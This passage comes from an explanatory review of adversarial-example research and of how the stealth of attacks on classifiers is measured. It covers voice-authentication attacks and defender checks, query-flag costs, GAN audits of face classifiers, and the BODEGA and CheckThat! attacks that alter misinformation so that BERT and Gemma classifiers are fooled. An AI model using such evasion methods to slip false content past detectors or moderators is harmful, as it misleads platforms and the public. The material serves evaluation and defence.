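A second component of ECLIPSE uses a substitute model to decide which parts of the image to work on. Removing it made the attack easier for software to detect, raising the detector's AUC from 0.50 to 0.71, but over 60% of people saw no difference between the versions.

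### Voice recordings and what a defender can check

The same separation appears in audio. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, studied classifiers that identify people by their voices, which some banks use to authenticate customers. They argue that earlier research was too strict in requiring altered recordings to be indistinguishable from the originals, because a bank's investigator never hears the original. They also argue that it made attacks too easy by assuming that the defender could only listen.

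Their defender can inspect the recording at each stage of processing. Many of these systems first turn the sound into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each pitch is at each moment. Travers and colleagues describe three controls:

- **Symmetry.** In one of the systems they tested, a spectrogram made from real sound has two halves that mirror each other. One line of code checks this, and it caught every attack that changed the spectrogram directly. An attacker can preserve the symmetry, but the alteration then has to be about twice as large.
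- **High frequencies.** People hear very high pitches poorly, so one attack puts its changes there. Ordinary voice equipment largely removes those pitches anyway. After 1,000 rounds of this attack, the classifier's accuracy was 31.3%. When the defender filtered out everything above 7 kHz, it was 79.3%, and with a stricter filter at 6.5 kHz it was 92%.
- **Reconstruction.** Some attacks cover a spoken command with noise that later processing removes. A defender could turn the processed spectrogram back into sound and listen to that. The researchers did not test this control.

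The filter plays much the same role for sound as JPEG compression does for images. It can defeat an attack without detecting anything, so its effect belongs in the measure of efficacy.

Travers and colleagues call an attack *covert* if it passes listeners but leaves traces in the processing, and *surreptitious* if it passes both kinds of inspection. To build a surreptitious attack, they limited the change to the recording and also penalised the change to the spectrogram. With the classifier's accuracy cut to 40%, adding the penalty halved the change to the spectrogram but increased the change to the recording by about a quarter. An attacker can therefore reduce the risk of detection by software by accepting a slightly higher risk that listeners will notice.

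The researchers did not test the joint attack against a working detector, though. They inferred its stealth from a proxy, the smaller change to the spectrogram. The attack also required full knowledge of the system. When they designed alterations on a substitute system, the spectrogram changes were about ten times as large, and adding the penalty made them larger still.

### What 119 listeners thought was normal

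For the listening study, Travers and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and trained them briefly with six labelled recordings. The workers then rated 30 recordings as normal, abnormal or unsure. The test included three plain tones with no voice, and the researchers rejected anyone who called one of these normal. Of 150 workers, 119 passed this and the other checks, a much better result than the failed Mechanical Turk trial for *Hide and Seek*.

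In earlier audio studies, researchers often asked whether a recording was noisy or clean. Travers and colleagues instead asked whether it was plausible for its particular use, because a noisy phone call may be ordinary and a clean recording of a song would be suspicious when a bank expects a customer's voice.

The overt setting allowed changes of up to 0.1, a hundred times the size of the change in the stealth setting. The table also includes an attack that hides a command in a song.

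| Recording | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
| Unaltered, chosen at random | 30.04% |
| Unaltered, chosen for being noisy | 46.22% |
| Standard attack | about 49% |
| Joint attack | 61.77% |
| Attack that imitates another recording's features | 75.63% |
| Command hidden in a song | 93.7% |
| Inserted tone | 94.4% |

The paper doesn't state the standard attack's figure. Listeners called its recordings normal about five percentage points more often than the noisy unaltered ones, and 1.68% were unsure, which leaves about 49% for abnormal. Listeners therefore accepted the attack's recordings in roughly half of their ratings, although the researchers considered the changes clearly audible. Two of the six training recordings came from this attack, so listeners had already had a chance to learn how it sounds.

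This is reasonable evidence that an audible change can still be plausible, though how plausible depends on the comparison. For the joint attack, d′ is 0.82 against the random unaltered recordings and 0.39 against the noisy ones. A bank should compare altered recordings with a representative sample of the calls it receives, including noisy ones. The study had only two deliberately noisy unaltered recordings, so one odd recording could shift the result considerably, no matter how many people listened.

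In the stealth setting, listeners called recordings altered by the standard and joint attacks normal almost as often as clean unaltered recordings (within 4.75 percentage points), and at least 13.74 points more often than random unaltered recordings. Altering a recording is unlikely to make it sound more natural, so the second difference probably arose because the researchers chose recordings with little noise to alter, while the random group could include noisy ones. Comparing the altered recordings with their own unaltered versions would have been fairer.

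The joint attack did no better with listeners than the standard one in this setting. Its rate of abnormal ratings was only 1.46 points lower, and most of that difference came from listeners who were unsure. Even this small advantage may be due to the training, which had covered the standard attack but not the joint one. The case for the joint attack therefore depends on its smaller change to the spectrogram, which listeners couldn't judge.

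### Other questions for listeners

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, calls human perception the most direct measure of whether an alteration is imperceptible. But listening tests use different questions. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), 25 people judged whether recordings were clean. They called 82% of the originals clean and 36% of those altered by an attack that uses the limits of human hearing. Counting every answer other than "clean" as a flag gives a detection rate of 64%, a false-alarm rate of 18% and a d′ of about 1.27. The listeners could usually hear that something was wrong with the altered recordings, but the test didn't measure whether they would have distrusted them on a phone line.

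*AS2T* (2022) asked people whether two recordings came from the same speaker. They said yes for 42.1% of pairs that included a very slightly altered recording and 45.2% of genuine pairs. Because listeners failed to confirm the match in more than half of the genuine pairs, the small gap between these figures is weak evidence that the alteration did no harm. Listeners also judged only the speaker's identity, not whether the recordings sounded tampered with.

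### The cost of flagged attempts

All these measures apply to the finished input. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier usually has to submit many unfinished inputs first, and some may attract attention, so Panebianco and colleagues counted requests. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) argues that the total is an incomplete measure, because a content filter treats an ordinary holiday photograph very differently from a prohibited one.

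They call an attempt *flagged* if the classifier assigns it to the class the attacker wants to escape, whether or not anything about it suggests tampering. Enough flags can lead a platform to suspend the account. Their measure of cost is

cost = (all attempts × base cost) + (flagged attempts × cost of a flag)

In their tests on ImageNet, existing attacks had between 50% and 84% of their attempts flagged. They also compared two versions of one attack, RayS, on a commercial detector of sexual images. The original version needed 225 attempts, of which 172 were flagged. The version they designed to avoid flags needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If an ordinary attempt costs a tenth of a cent and a flag costs a dollar, the new version costs about $79 and the original about $172, even though the original needs fewer attempts.

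An attacker's true costs are hard to know. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published policies that a flagged upload costs an attacker at least a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. They recommend reporting total attempts and flagged attempts separately, so that others can apply their own cost estimates. Lunghi and colleagues counted failed payments in their card-fraud study for a similar reason.

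An attack can trigger few flags during its search and still produce a conspicuous image. The comparison on the commercial detector used changes of 32/255, four times the usual image budget, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people would notice them. ECLIPSE's finished images, by contrast, did fairly well with people, but the attack starts from the original and typically needs thousands of requests, most of which would probably be flagged if cats were prohibited content. Debenedetti and colleagues say that attacks of this type, which rely on confidence scores, would be obvious to a security system, and they doubt that such a system would reveal its scores.

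Some software detectors look for an attacker's search by comparing successive requests and flagging a series that is too similar. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that harmless requests, such as consecutive stills from a security camera, can also trigger these detectors. Their false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured on ordinary sequences of requests, because a test on unrelated single images would not reveal the problem.

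## A face classifier audited for fooling power, size of change and plausibility

The Nashville photo filter changes a picture heavily, yet most students accepted the result when they couldn't see the original. An auditor can search for large but plausible changes like this by scoring plausibility separately from size. In *Plausible Counterfactuals*, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020) did this for a classifier that labels photographs of faces as male or female. They wanted changes that a person could make without a computer, such as dyeing their hair. In *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022) extended the method to six classifiers.

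### Counterfactual examples and the networks that draw them

A *counterfactual example* is an input altered to show what would have had to be different for a model to give another output. *CountARFactuals* (Dandl, Blesch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a refused loan applicant who learns that the model would have approved the loan if their salary had been €5,000 higher. Researchers developed counterfactuals to explain a model's decisions. Unlike an adversarial example, a counterfactual doesn't have to make the model err, because a higher salary may be a good reason to approve a loan.

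Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser generated altered faces with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator scores how real an image looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate real photographs from generated images, and the generator to produce images that get higher scores.

Their GAN, AttGAN, edits existing photographs. It compresses a photograph into a list of numbers, then redraws the face from those numbers and a second list that sets the strength of 13 attributes. These are baldness, a fringe, black, blonde and brown hair, bushy eyebrows, glasses, gender, an open mouth, a moustache, the absence of a beard, pale skin and age. The researchers took the photographs from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, and shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels.

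### Three scores for each edited face

The audit of a single photograph works as follows:

1. Create a set of random edits to the photograph's attributes.
2. Have the generator redraw the face with each edit.
3. Submit each new face to the audited classifier and to the discriminator.
4. Score each face for adversarial power, change intensity and plausibility.
5. Keep the edits with the best combinations of scores, vary them to make new ones, and repeat.

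The auditor needs only the classifier's output scores, because the classifier takes no part in training the GAN.

*Adversarial power* measures how far the edit moves the classifier's output. It is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier still gives to the original label. A man's face that the classifier still calls male with 90% probability scores 0.11. At 50% the score is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. With two classes, the edit changes the classifier's answer once its power exceeds 0.69, because p is then below 50%.

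*Change intensity* is the L2 norm of the edit to the attributes. The calculation doesn't use pixels, so an edit of 0.5 to hair colour counts the same as an edit of 0.5 to the eyebrows, even though hair covers much more of the picture.

*Plausibility* depends on the difference between the discriminator's scores for the original and edited faces. In the 2022 version, it is 1 minus the drop in score. If the original scores 0.8 and the edited face 0.7, plausibility is 0.9. It exceeds 1 when the discriminator rates the edited face as more real than the original photograph. Del Ser and colleagues treat values of 0.5 or more as plausible, but they didn't derive that cut-off from human judgements.

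### Pareto dominance

LowProFool, the attack on loan applications, needed a number λ to fix in advance how much efficacy the auditor would give up for stealth. The face audit avoids that choice by comparing candidates on all three objectives at once. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Here are five invented edits to a man's face:

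| Edit | Adversarial power (higher is better) | Change intensity (lower is better) | Plausibility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly open mouth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Blonde hair | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Blonde hair and glasses | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Pale skin | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Glasses and a fringe | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Blonde hair dominates glasses and a fringe because it has more power, needs a smaller change and is more plausible. No edit dominates any of the other four, so they form the Pareto front. Pale skin, for example, is the least plausible edit in the table, but no other edit achieves as much power with so small a change.

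An edit can be on the front without fooling the classifier. The classifier still gives the man with the slightly open mouth an 82% probability of being male, and that edit has a power of only 0.2. Making no edit would also be on the front, since no change can be smaller than zero. The auditor has to discard such candidates afterwards. Requiring a power above 0.69 and a plausibility of at least 0.5 leaves blonde hair, with or without glasses, and the auditor can then choose between a smaller change and a stronger effect.

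### Blonde hair and the retrained classifier

In the 2020 audit, the search repeatedly gave men blond hair to make the classifier classify them as female, and darkened women's hair to make it classify them as male. Women's faces generally needed larger edits. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser suspected that the classifier had learned to rely on hair colour because the training photographs included more blonde women than blond men. To check, they removed every blonde woman from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the audit.

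This time, the probability of "male" for a man's face fell sharply even in versions without blonde hair. The search changed a woman's fringe and apparent age to make the classifier label her "male", though hair colour still seemed to have some influence.

This experiment is the best evidence of bias in either paper, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and looked for a change in the effect. But they illustrate it with only one man and one woman, and give no counts over a larger set. Removing all the blonde women also left only men among the blond training faces, so the new classifier could have learned the opposite rule. Training on equal shares of blond men and blonde women would have been a better test.

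The generator may also have contributed to the result. It learned from the same celebrity photographs, so when it adds blonde hair it may add other features common among blonde women, such as make-up. An auditor could test this by recolouring only the hair in an ordinary photo editor.

### Six classifiers, one starting image each

In their 2022 paper, Del Ser and colleagues used a different GAN for each of six classifiers and evaluated 5,000 edits per search run. The shape of the Pareto front shows which objectives conflict, and the images along it give clues about what the classifier relies on.

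| Classifier | Accuracy | Starting image | Shape of the front | What the edits changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe or other footwear | 94% | Man's shoe | Wide range of scores | Colour and brightness |
| Male or female | 98% | Man's face | Wide range, but small, powerful edits were mostly implausible | Brightness, blonde hair, glasses, smile |
| 1,000 kinds of object | 75% | Fiddler crab, aiming for "pyjamas" | Nothing both powerful and clearly plausible | Colour |
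| Chair or Xbox (3D shapes) | 96% | Chair | Plotted without comment | Denser middle |
| Cathedral or office | 98% | Cathedral | Narrow range of adversarial power | Whiter sky |
| Handwritten digits | 96% | 4, aiming for 8 | Plotted without comment | Missing pieces of the digit |

The face audit started from a photograph of the actor Viggo Mortensen. The edits that moved the classifier most strongly towards "female" gave him long blonde hair. Edits that added glasses to move it in the same direction also gave him blonde hair and an open smile. In the training data, men wore glasses more often than women, but most faces with all three attributes belonged to women. An auditor who changed one attribute at a time could have missed the effect of the combination.

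The cathedral result points to a gap in the training data, which contained no cathedrals under a completely overcast sky. An unaltered photograph taken on an overcast day might therefore mislead the classifier. It is unclear how often this would happen. Del Ser and colleagues write that the background changes can completely fool the model, but elsewhere that success isn't guaranteed.

For the chair, a map of the regions that most influenced the classifier highlighted the backrest, a flat rectangle like the Xbox. The researchers also note that every object in the dataset had been scaled to the same size, so the classifier couldn't use the difference in size between a chair and an Xbox.

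A wide front can still consist of images that look alike. The edited shoes covered a wide range of scores, but the examples shown in the paper looked nearly identical apart from their colour. Del Ser and colleagues conclude that the classifier is very sensitive to colour. They also point out that the training shoes mostly share one shape and orientation, so the search could change little else while keeping the shoe plausible.

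Each audit started from one randomly chosen image, so the findings can guide further testing but can't show how often a classifier would fail in the same way. Neither paper reports an attack success rate. Apart from the 1,000-class model, the classifiers were small networks built from 300 to 9,000 examples, which may have made them unusually easy to mislead.

### Why the smallest change can be implausible

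In the face audit, small edits with high adversarial power generally had low plausibility scores. Dandl and colleagues explain that this conflict arises because real data often form clusters with little between them, and the decision boundary may run through the gap.

Suppose one measurement separates two classes, with one class clustered around 2, the other around 8, and the boundary at 5. For an input at 2, the smallest successful change is just over 3, but it ends where hardly any real inputs lie. Reaching a typical member of the other class requires a change of about 6. If real inputs were common right up to the boundary on both sides, a small change could also be plausible.

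When a classifier uses several measurements, a believable alteration may have to change more of them than the smallest alteration would. Dandl and colleagues looked for changes that would turn the predicted quality of a batch of Taiwanese coffee from bad to good. One version only raised the farm's altitude from 800 to 953 metres. Another changed the country to Colombia, the plant variety from Typica to Caturra and the altitude to 1,736 metres. Changing only the country would have been a smaller edit, but few Colombian batches in the data were Typica, and Caturra was the most common variety there.

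The choice of plausibility measure also matters. A common measure, the distance from the altered record to the nearest real record, can give a good score to a record in a gap in the data if one real record lies nearby at the edge of a cluster. Dandl and colleagues used a method built from decision trees to estimate how common records are in each region. They compared both measures on artificial data, where they knew the true answer, and found a median rank correlation with it of 0.84 for their measure and 0.69 for the nearest-record distance.

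Dandl and colleagues acknowledge that how plausible people find a record is a separate question. Men with pink hair are rare in most photo collections, but a guard who meets one has no reason to doubt that he is real.

### The discriminator as a proxy for a person

A discriminator is a weak substitute for a human operator, partly because it isn't independent of the images it scores. AttGAN's generator learned to produce faces that its discriminator would score highly. The search then tries thousands of edits and favours those with high scores, including any that the discriminator overrates.

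Discriminators can also be biased in how they score genuine photographs. Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, tested the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a widely used image generator, on the face photographs it was trained on. They asked 300 people to judge the race of faces from the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring photographs. The raters labelled most of the people in the top group White and none of them Black. Black was the most common label in the bottom group.

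The scores also rose with brightness, although very bright photographs were uncommon in the training data. In a second set of photographs, which Grissom and colleagues collected from the web, men with long hair scored lower than men with short hair, and Black men with long hair scored lowest. All of these photographs showed real people, so a cut-off on such a score would produce a higher false-alarm rate for some groups than for others.

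Neither face audit checked AttGAN's discriminator for similar biases. If it has them, brightening a face would raise its plausibility score, and brightness was one of the main things the 2022 search changed. Long hair on a man would lower the score, though few people would take it as a sign of tampering.

The digit audit shows more directly that the score can fail to match human judgement. Many of the edited digits had pieces missing, so Del Ser and colleagues added a class of partly erased digits to the data and ran the audit again. The new images counted as plausible relative to the enlarged dataset, but the researchers report that these images "do not resemble a numerical digit". The discriminator score measures resemblance to the GAN's training data, so it is a useful guide to what people will believe only if they would find everything in those data believable.

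### What human checks the researchers made

In both audits, only the researchers judged plausibility. In 2020, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser plotted the probability of "male" and the discriminator-based score for all the faces on each front. They report that the face where the two curves cross is usually the most plausible, which they confirmed by "simple visual inspection". It is hard to see why this should work in general, since the two quantities have no common unit and rescaling one would move the crossing to a different face.

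The 2022 paper shows the face pictures mainly with adjusted contrast, with the generator's actual output as a small inset. A reader who finds the larger pictures believable is judging images that neither the classifier nor the discriminator scored. *On generating trustworthy counterfactual explanations* (Del Ser, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, 2023) presents the same three objectives and six tasks. Its abstract describes the results as consistent with human knowledge but mentions no study with independent raters.

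*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared human ratings of counterfactual explanations with seven computed measures, though for tables of data and not for faces. In the study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all the examples, only one measure had a statistically significant correlation with people's overall ratings, at 0.31. That measure compares how close the altered record is to its new class with how close it is to any other class. The other six correlations were below 0.1.

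The overall figures hide opposite patterns. For mushrooms, people tended to give higher ratings when fewer features changed and the changes were smaller. For obesity, they gave higher ratings when the changed features were more independent of one another or more important to the model. For heart disease, no measure correlated significantly with the ratings. Combining measures did little to improve predictions of the ratings. In the paper's most detailed example, the best model used three measures and explained 33% of the variation in people's satisfaction, and adding more measures made the predictions worse.

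These results are a reason to distrust untested plausibility scores, but the study didn't measure stealth. Participants saw the original record beside the altered one, with the changes highlighted, and rated whether the explanation was plausible, not whether the record looked genuine. The study also had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

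In another study, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), 206 people rated 30 scenarios on eight qualities, including feasibility and trust, but not on whether the altered record could pass as real. Neither study tested how well a discriminator's score predicts what people notice in a face.

### Does the edited face keep its true class?

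An edited face may no longer belong to its original class, like the 3 that Tramèr and colleagues turned into a 5. The 2020 search could edit 13 attributes, including gender. When the search raises the "female" attribute, the generator may produce a woman's face, for which "female" is the right answer. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser describe the changed answers as classifier confusion, but they don't report how much of each edit went into gender. They could have locked that attribute, although beards, eyebrows and hair also affect whether people see a face as male or female.

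The same problem is more obvious in the attempt to turn a crab into pyjamas. If the generator fully succeeded, the picture would show pyjamas and the classifier would be right to label it that way. The useful results would be pictures that the classifier labels as pyjamas but people still recognise as crabs.

An auditor knows the correct label for a real man even if he dyes his hair, but a generated face belongs to no real person, so the auditor has to ask people what they see. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes an attack with GAN images in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labeled each image to verify that its true class differed from the classifier's answer. The experiments included gender classification on the same collection of celebrity photographs.

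An auditor could measure perceived class and stealth in one study. Reviewers would see, one at a time, ordinary photographs at the same low resolution, photographs that the generator had redrawn without edits, and edited faces. They would give each person's gender and say whether the picture looked altered. If they flagged the unedited redrawings as often as the edited faces, the generator's drawing style would be causing the suspicion, and the choice of edit would matter little.

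Suppose the auditor edits photographs of 200 men whom the classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then labels 100 of them female. If most reviewers still see a man in 40 of those 100 pictures, the audit has found 40 errors. If reviewers flag ten of those 40 as altered, the remaining 30 fool the classifier, still look like men and pass as unaltered. The joint success rate is 30 out of 200, or 15%.

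## Misinformation classifiers: one score for success and preserved meaning

A change to a photograph can be too faint to see, but Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different pieces of text are never entirely indistinguishable. The closest equivalent to invisible noise in text is replacing a letter with a lookalike, such as an l with a 1.

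Researchers who attack text classifiers therefore set other limits. Morris and colleagues illustrate four of them with changes to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. Writing "5umm3r's" and garbling other words changes too many characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and is grammatical, but a reader may suspect tampering because Shakespeare never used "gonna". Stealth in text usually means that the altered version keeps its meaning, reads naturally and doesn't look tampered with.

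Someone spreading misinformation has to get a post past moderators, who may remove it, and make the public believe it. Preserved meaning matters mainly for the public, because a moderator who understands a false claim can remove it for being false, even if the wording hides any tampering. Natural wording helps with both. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) cites an earlier attack that got a fake news story past a detector partly by using invented names such as "Donald Hobo", which would make most readers doubt the story.

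### How BODEGA scores an attack

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. It has four tasks, each with about 400 texts to attack:

- Partisan news: decide from its style whether a whole article comes from a heavily partisan source.
- Propaganda: decide whether a sentence uses any of 14 propaganda techniques, such as flag-waving.
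- Fact checking: decide whether passages from Wikipedia support or refute a claim.
- Rumours: decide whether a Twitter thread began with a post from an unreliable source.

The team trained four classifiers for each task: a small neural network built from scratch, BERT (a 2018 Google language model), and two versions of Google's more recent Gemma, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. They ran eight published attacks against each classifier. Most replace words, but DeepWordBug alters single characters and SCPN paraphrases the whole text. The attacker sees the classifier's numerical score and may submit any number of versions of a text.

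For each text, the benchmark calculates

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

*Confusion* is 1 if the classifier changes its decision and 0 if it doesn't. *Semantic similarity* comes from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. The benchmark limits BLEURT's output to the range from 0 to 1 and, for longer texts, pairs up the sentences and averages their ratings. *Character similarity* is 1 minus the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer text. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Changing "homes" to "houses" takes two such edits, so the similarity would be 0.99 if the longer text had 200 characters. The attack's overall score is the average over the texts, with every failure counted as zero.

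In the benchmark's untargeted runs, confusion includes any changed decision, even if the classifier was wrong at first and the alteration corrected it, so it differs slightly from the attack success rate. The targeted runs use only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly flagged, which is closer to what a propagandist wants.

### What the product hides

Here are three invented attacks on the same ten texts. To keep the arithmetic simple, the similarities are the same for every text on which an attack succeeds.

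| Attack | Texts that fool the classifier | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.448 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.466 |
| C | 10 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.465 |

B ranks above A, although A fools the classifier on three more texts. Whether B is the greater threat depends on whether A's texts still make their original claims, which a similarity of 0.70 doesn't establish. C scores almost the same as B, but all ten of its texts may have changed meaning.

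Near-ties like these occur in the real results. On partisan news, the PWWS attack scored 0.37 and BAE scored 0.36. PWWS changed 79% of the decisions with an average semantic similarity of 0.48, while BAE changed 60% with a similarity of 0.61. A platform that publishes whatever its classifier accepts should worry more about PWWS. In the product, unlike in the joint success rate, a high value on one factor can make up for a low value on another.

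Both similarity factors compare the altered text with its original, which neither a moderator nor the public normally sees. No factor measures whether the text reads naturally. A fluent paraphrase scores lower because its characters differ from the original's, while a tiny edit that ruins the text can score very well. In one high-scoring example from fact checking, an attack changed "an American 1986 film" to "an American 1987 film" in a claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*. The evidence gives the date as 1986, so this one-character edit made a true claim false, and a classifier that correctly switched from "supported" to "refuted" would still count as fooled.

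Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that an ideal measure would weight the factors differently for each kind of text, and that finding those weights would require a study of human judgements.

### Results on the four tasks

The table gives the highest-scoring attack for each task in the untargeted runs, averaged over the four classifiers.

| Task | Best attack | Score | Decisions changed | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | Versions submitted per text |
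|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan news | BERT-ATTACK | 0.56 | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 910 |
| Propaganda | Genetic | 0.49 | 84% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 887 |
| Fact checking | BERT-ATTACK | 0.57 | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 153 |
| Rumours | BERT-ATTACK | 0.25 | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 860 |

BERT-ATTACK finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and replaces them with words that BERT predicts from the context. The Genetic attack combines altered versions of the text over many rounds. Rumours were the hardest to attack, perhaps because each thread contains many posts that provide separate evidence. The semantic score is also least reliable for rumours, because tweets differ greatly from ordinary prose.

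The more accurate classifiers were not reliably harder to attack. In the targeted fact-checking runs, the best attack scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the larger Gemma model. On partisan news, the best scores were 0.57 against BERT and 0.31 against Gemma. We can't tell from the combined score alone whether an attack fooled one model more often or made smaller changes to the text.

The researchers also read the 20 highest-scoring altered texts in each of the four tasks, all made by BERT-ATTACK against the smallest classifier. They judged that 66 of the 80 (82.5%) kept enough of the original meaning. Of the 14 failures, eight were rumours, five were fact-checking texts and one was partisan news. Partisan news had so few because a long article repeats its message, so one odd word rarely matters. The share that kept enough meaning was probably lower among texts with lower scores.

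Przybyła and colleagues noticed that people could easily spot many of the alterations. They suggest that platforms use classifiers to decide what moderators should look at first and leave the final decision to the moderators. The suggestion is sensible, but they didn't test it with moderators.

### CheckThat! 2024: the ranking turned upside down

A year later, the benchmark became the basis of a competition, described in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024). Six teams attacked three classifiers on the four BODEGA tasks and a fifth task about COVID-19. One classifier, which the organisers revealed only a week before the deadline, was a language model they had retrained on altered texts to make it more robust.

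The official ranking used the BODEGA score averaged over all 15 combinations of task and classifier. OpenFact won with 0.75, TextTrojaners came second with 0.71, and SINAI came last with 0.35.

The organisers then had people judge 100 successful alterations from each team on whether they kept the original meaning. They did this only for fact checking with the surprise classifier, so the table gives the automatic results for that combination. The last column multiplies the share of decisions changed by the share of judged alterations that kept the meaning, which is valid here because the judges saw only successful alterations.

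| Team | What it mainly changed | BODEGA score | Decisions changed | Semantic similarity | Meaning kept, according to people | Decision changed and meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextTrojaners | Words | 0.82 | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |
| OpenFact | Words | 0.80 | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
| TurQUaz | Characters and spaces | 0.71 | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Words | 0.66 | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
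| MMU_NLP | Words and characters | 0.51 | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Lookalike characters | 0.44 | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |

The human ranking nearly reverses the automatic one (rank correlation −0.94). The two attacks with the highest automatic scores changed the meaning of about nine texts in ten, often by altering a date, a place or a name. BLEURT's similarity scores didn't reflect these changes. TextTrojaners scored 0.84 and TurQUaz 0.75, although people judged that TurQUaz had kept the meaning almost nine times as often. Across the six teams, the rank correlation between BLEURT's scores and the human judgements was only 0.09.

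Neither ranking identifies the most effective attack. MMU_NLP and TurQUaz have the best results in the last column, but with 100 judgements per team the difference between them could easily be chance. SINAI's alterations preserved the texts' meaning best but failed on half of the texts.

The organisers had chosen fact checking because it was the hardest task to score automatically. The reversal would probably be milder for partisan news, where a changed date seldom affects the message. The judgements were also somewhat subjective. One competitor and one organiser judged each pair, and another organiser settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two judges gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

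SINAI's 99% doesn't show that lookalike letters can deceive the eye, although Przybyła and colleagues take it as a sign that they can. The judges saw the original beside the altered text, with the differences highlighted, and had to say only whether the meaning was the same. A person can understand "c1imate" and still find it suspicious. Elsewhere in the paper, the organisers accept that readers may reject a message with oddly shaped letters and that the competition didn't measure this.

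### What 378 readers suspected

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people whether altered texts looked tampered with. They tested nine attacks that replace words and left out attacks that change single characters, which they consider easy for people to notice and for a spelling checker to undo. The texts were film and restaurant reviews of up to 50 words, which the classifiers labelled positive or negative.

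Each of the 378 participants first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time and without the originals. They labelled each review as positive or negative and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

| Reviews | Given the correct label | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| All altered | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Altered by BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
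| Altered by FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| Altered by Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| Altered by PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |

The overall detection and false-alarm rates give a d′ of 1.05, so readers could tell altered reviews from unaltered ones fairly well. FGA was the least suspicious of the nine attacks, but even its d′ was about 0.70.

The paper reports that people put 28% of the altered reviews in a different class from the originals. They also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations account for roughly 17 of those 28 percentage points.

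The attacks that best preserved a review's meaning were not always the ones that looked most genuine. People labelled Kuleshov's reviews correctly almost as often as unaltered ones, but suspected nearly two thirds of them. They suspected BAE's reviews less often, but labelled them correctly only slightly more often than chance. Six of the nine attacks were on the Pareto front, so a single ranking would not represent them fairly.

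Participants suspected altered reviews less often when they found the meaning clear. They suspected 25.5% of the reviews they rated "very clear", close to the rate for unaltered reviews, and 86.8% of those they rated "not clear". The same person rated clarity and reported suspicion, so some participants may have called a review unclear because they already thought it was fake.

Grammar errors that people noticed may have made them more suspicious of a review, although Dyrmishi and colleagues report the opposite. The questionnaire asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, and the suspicion rate was 44.6% for "yes" and 73.0% for "no". If those labels refer to the question as printed, bad grammar made people more suspicious, as one would expect. Another result also supports this reading. BERT-ATTACK had the lowest rate of grammar errors when people saw its reviews without the originals,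 but the highest rate of added errors when they saw both.

The 60.3% may also be higher than an auditor would find for the same attacks in ordinary use. The researchers sampled evenly across alteration sizes, up to 40% of the words, and people became more suspicious as more words changed. An attack that usually needs only one or two replacements would arouse less suspicion than it did here. The result may not carry over to news, because readers may forgive clumsy wording in an amateur's film review that they wouldn't forgive in a newspaper article.

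### Success once meaning and grammar count

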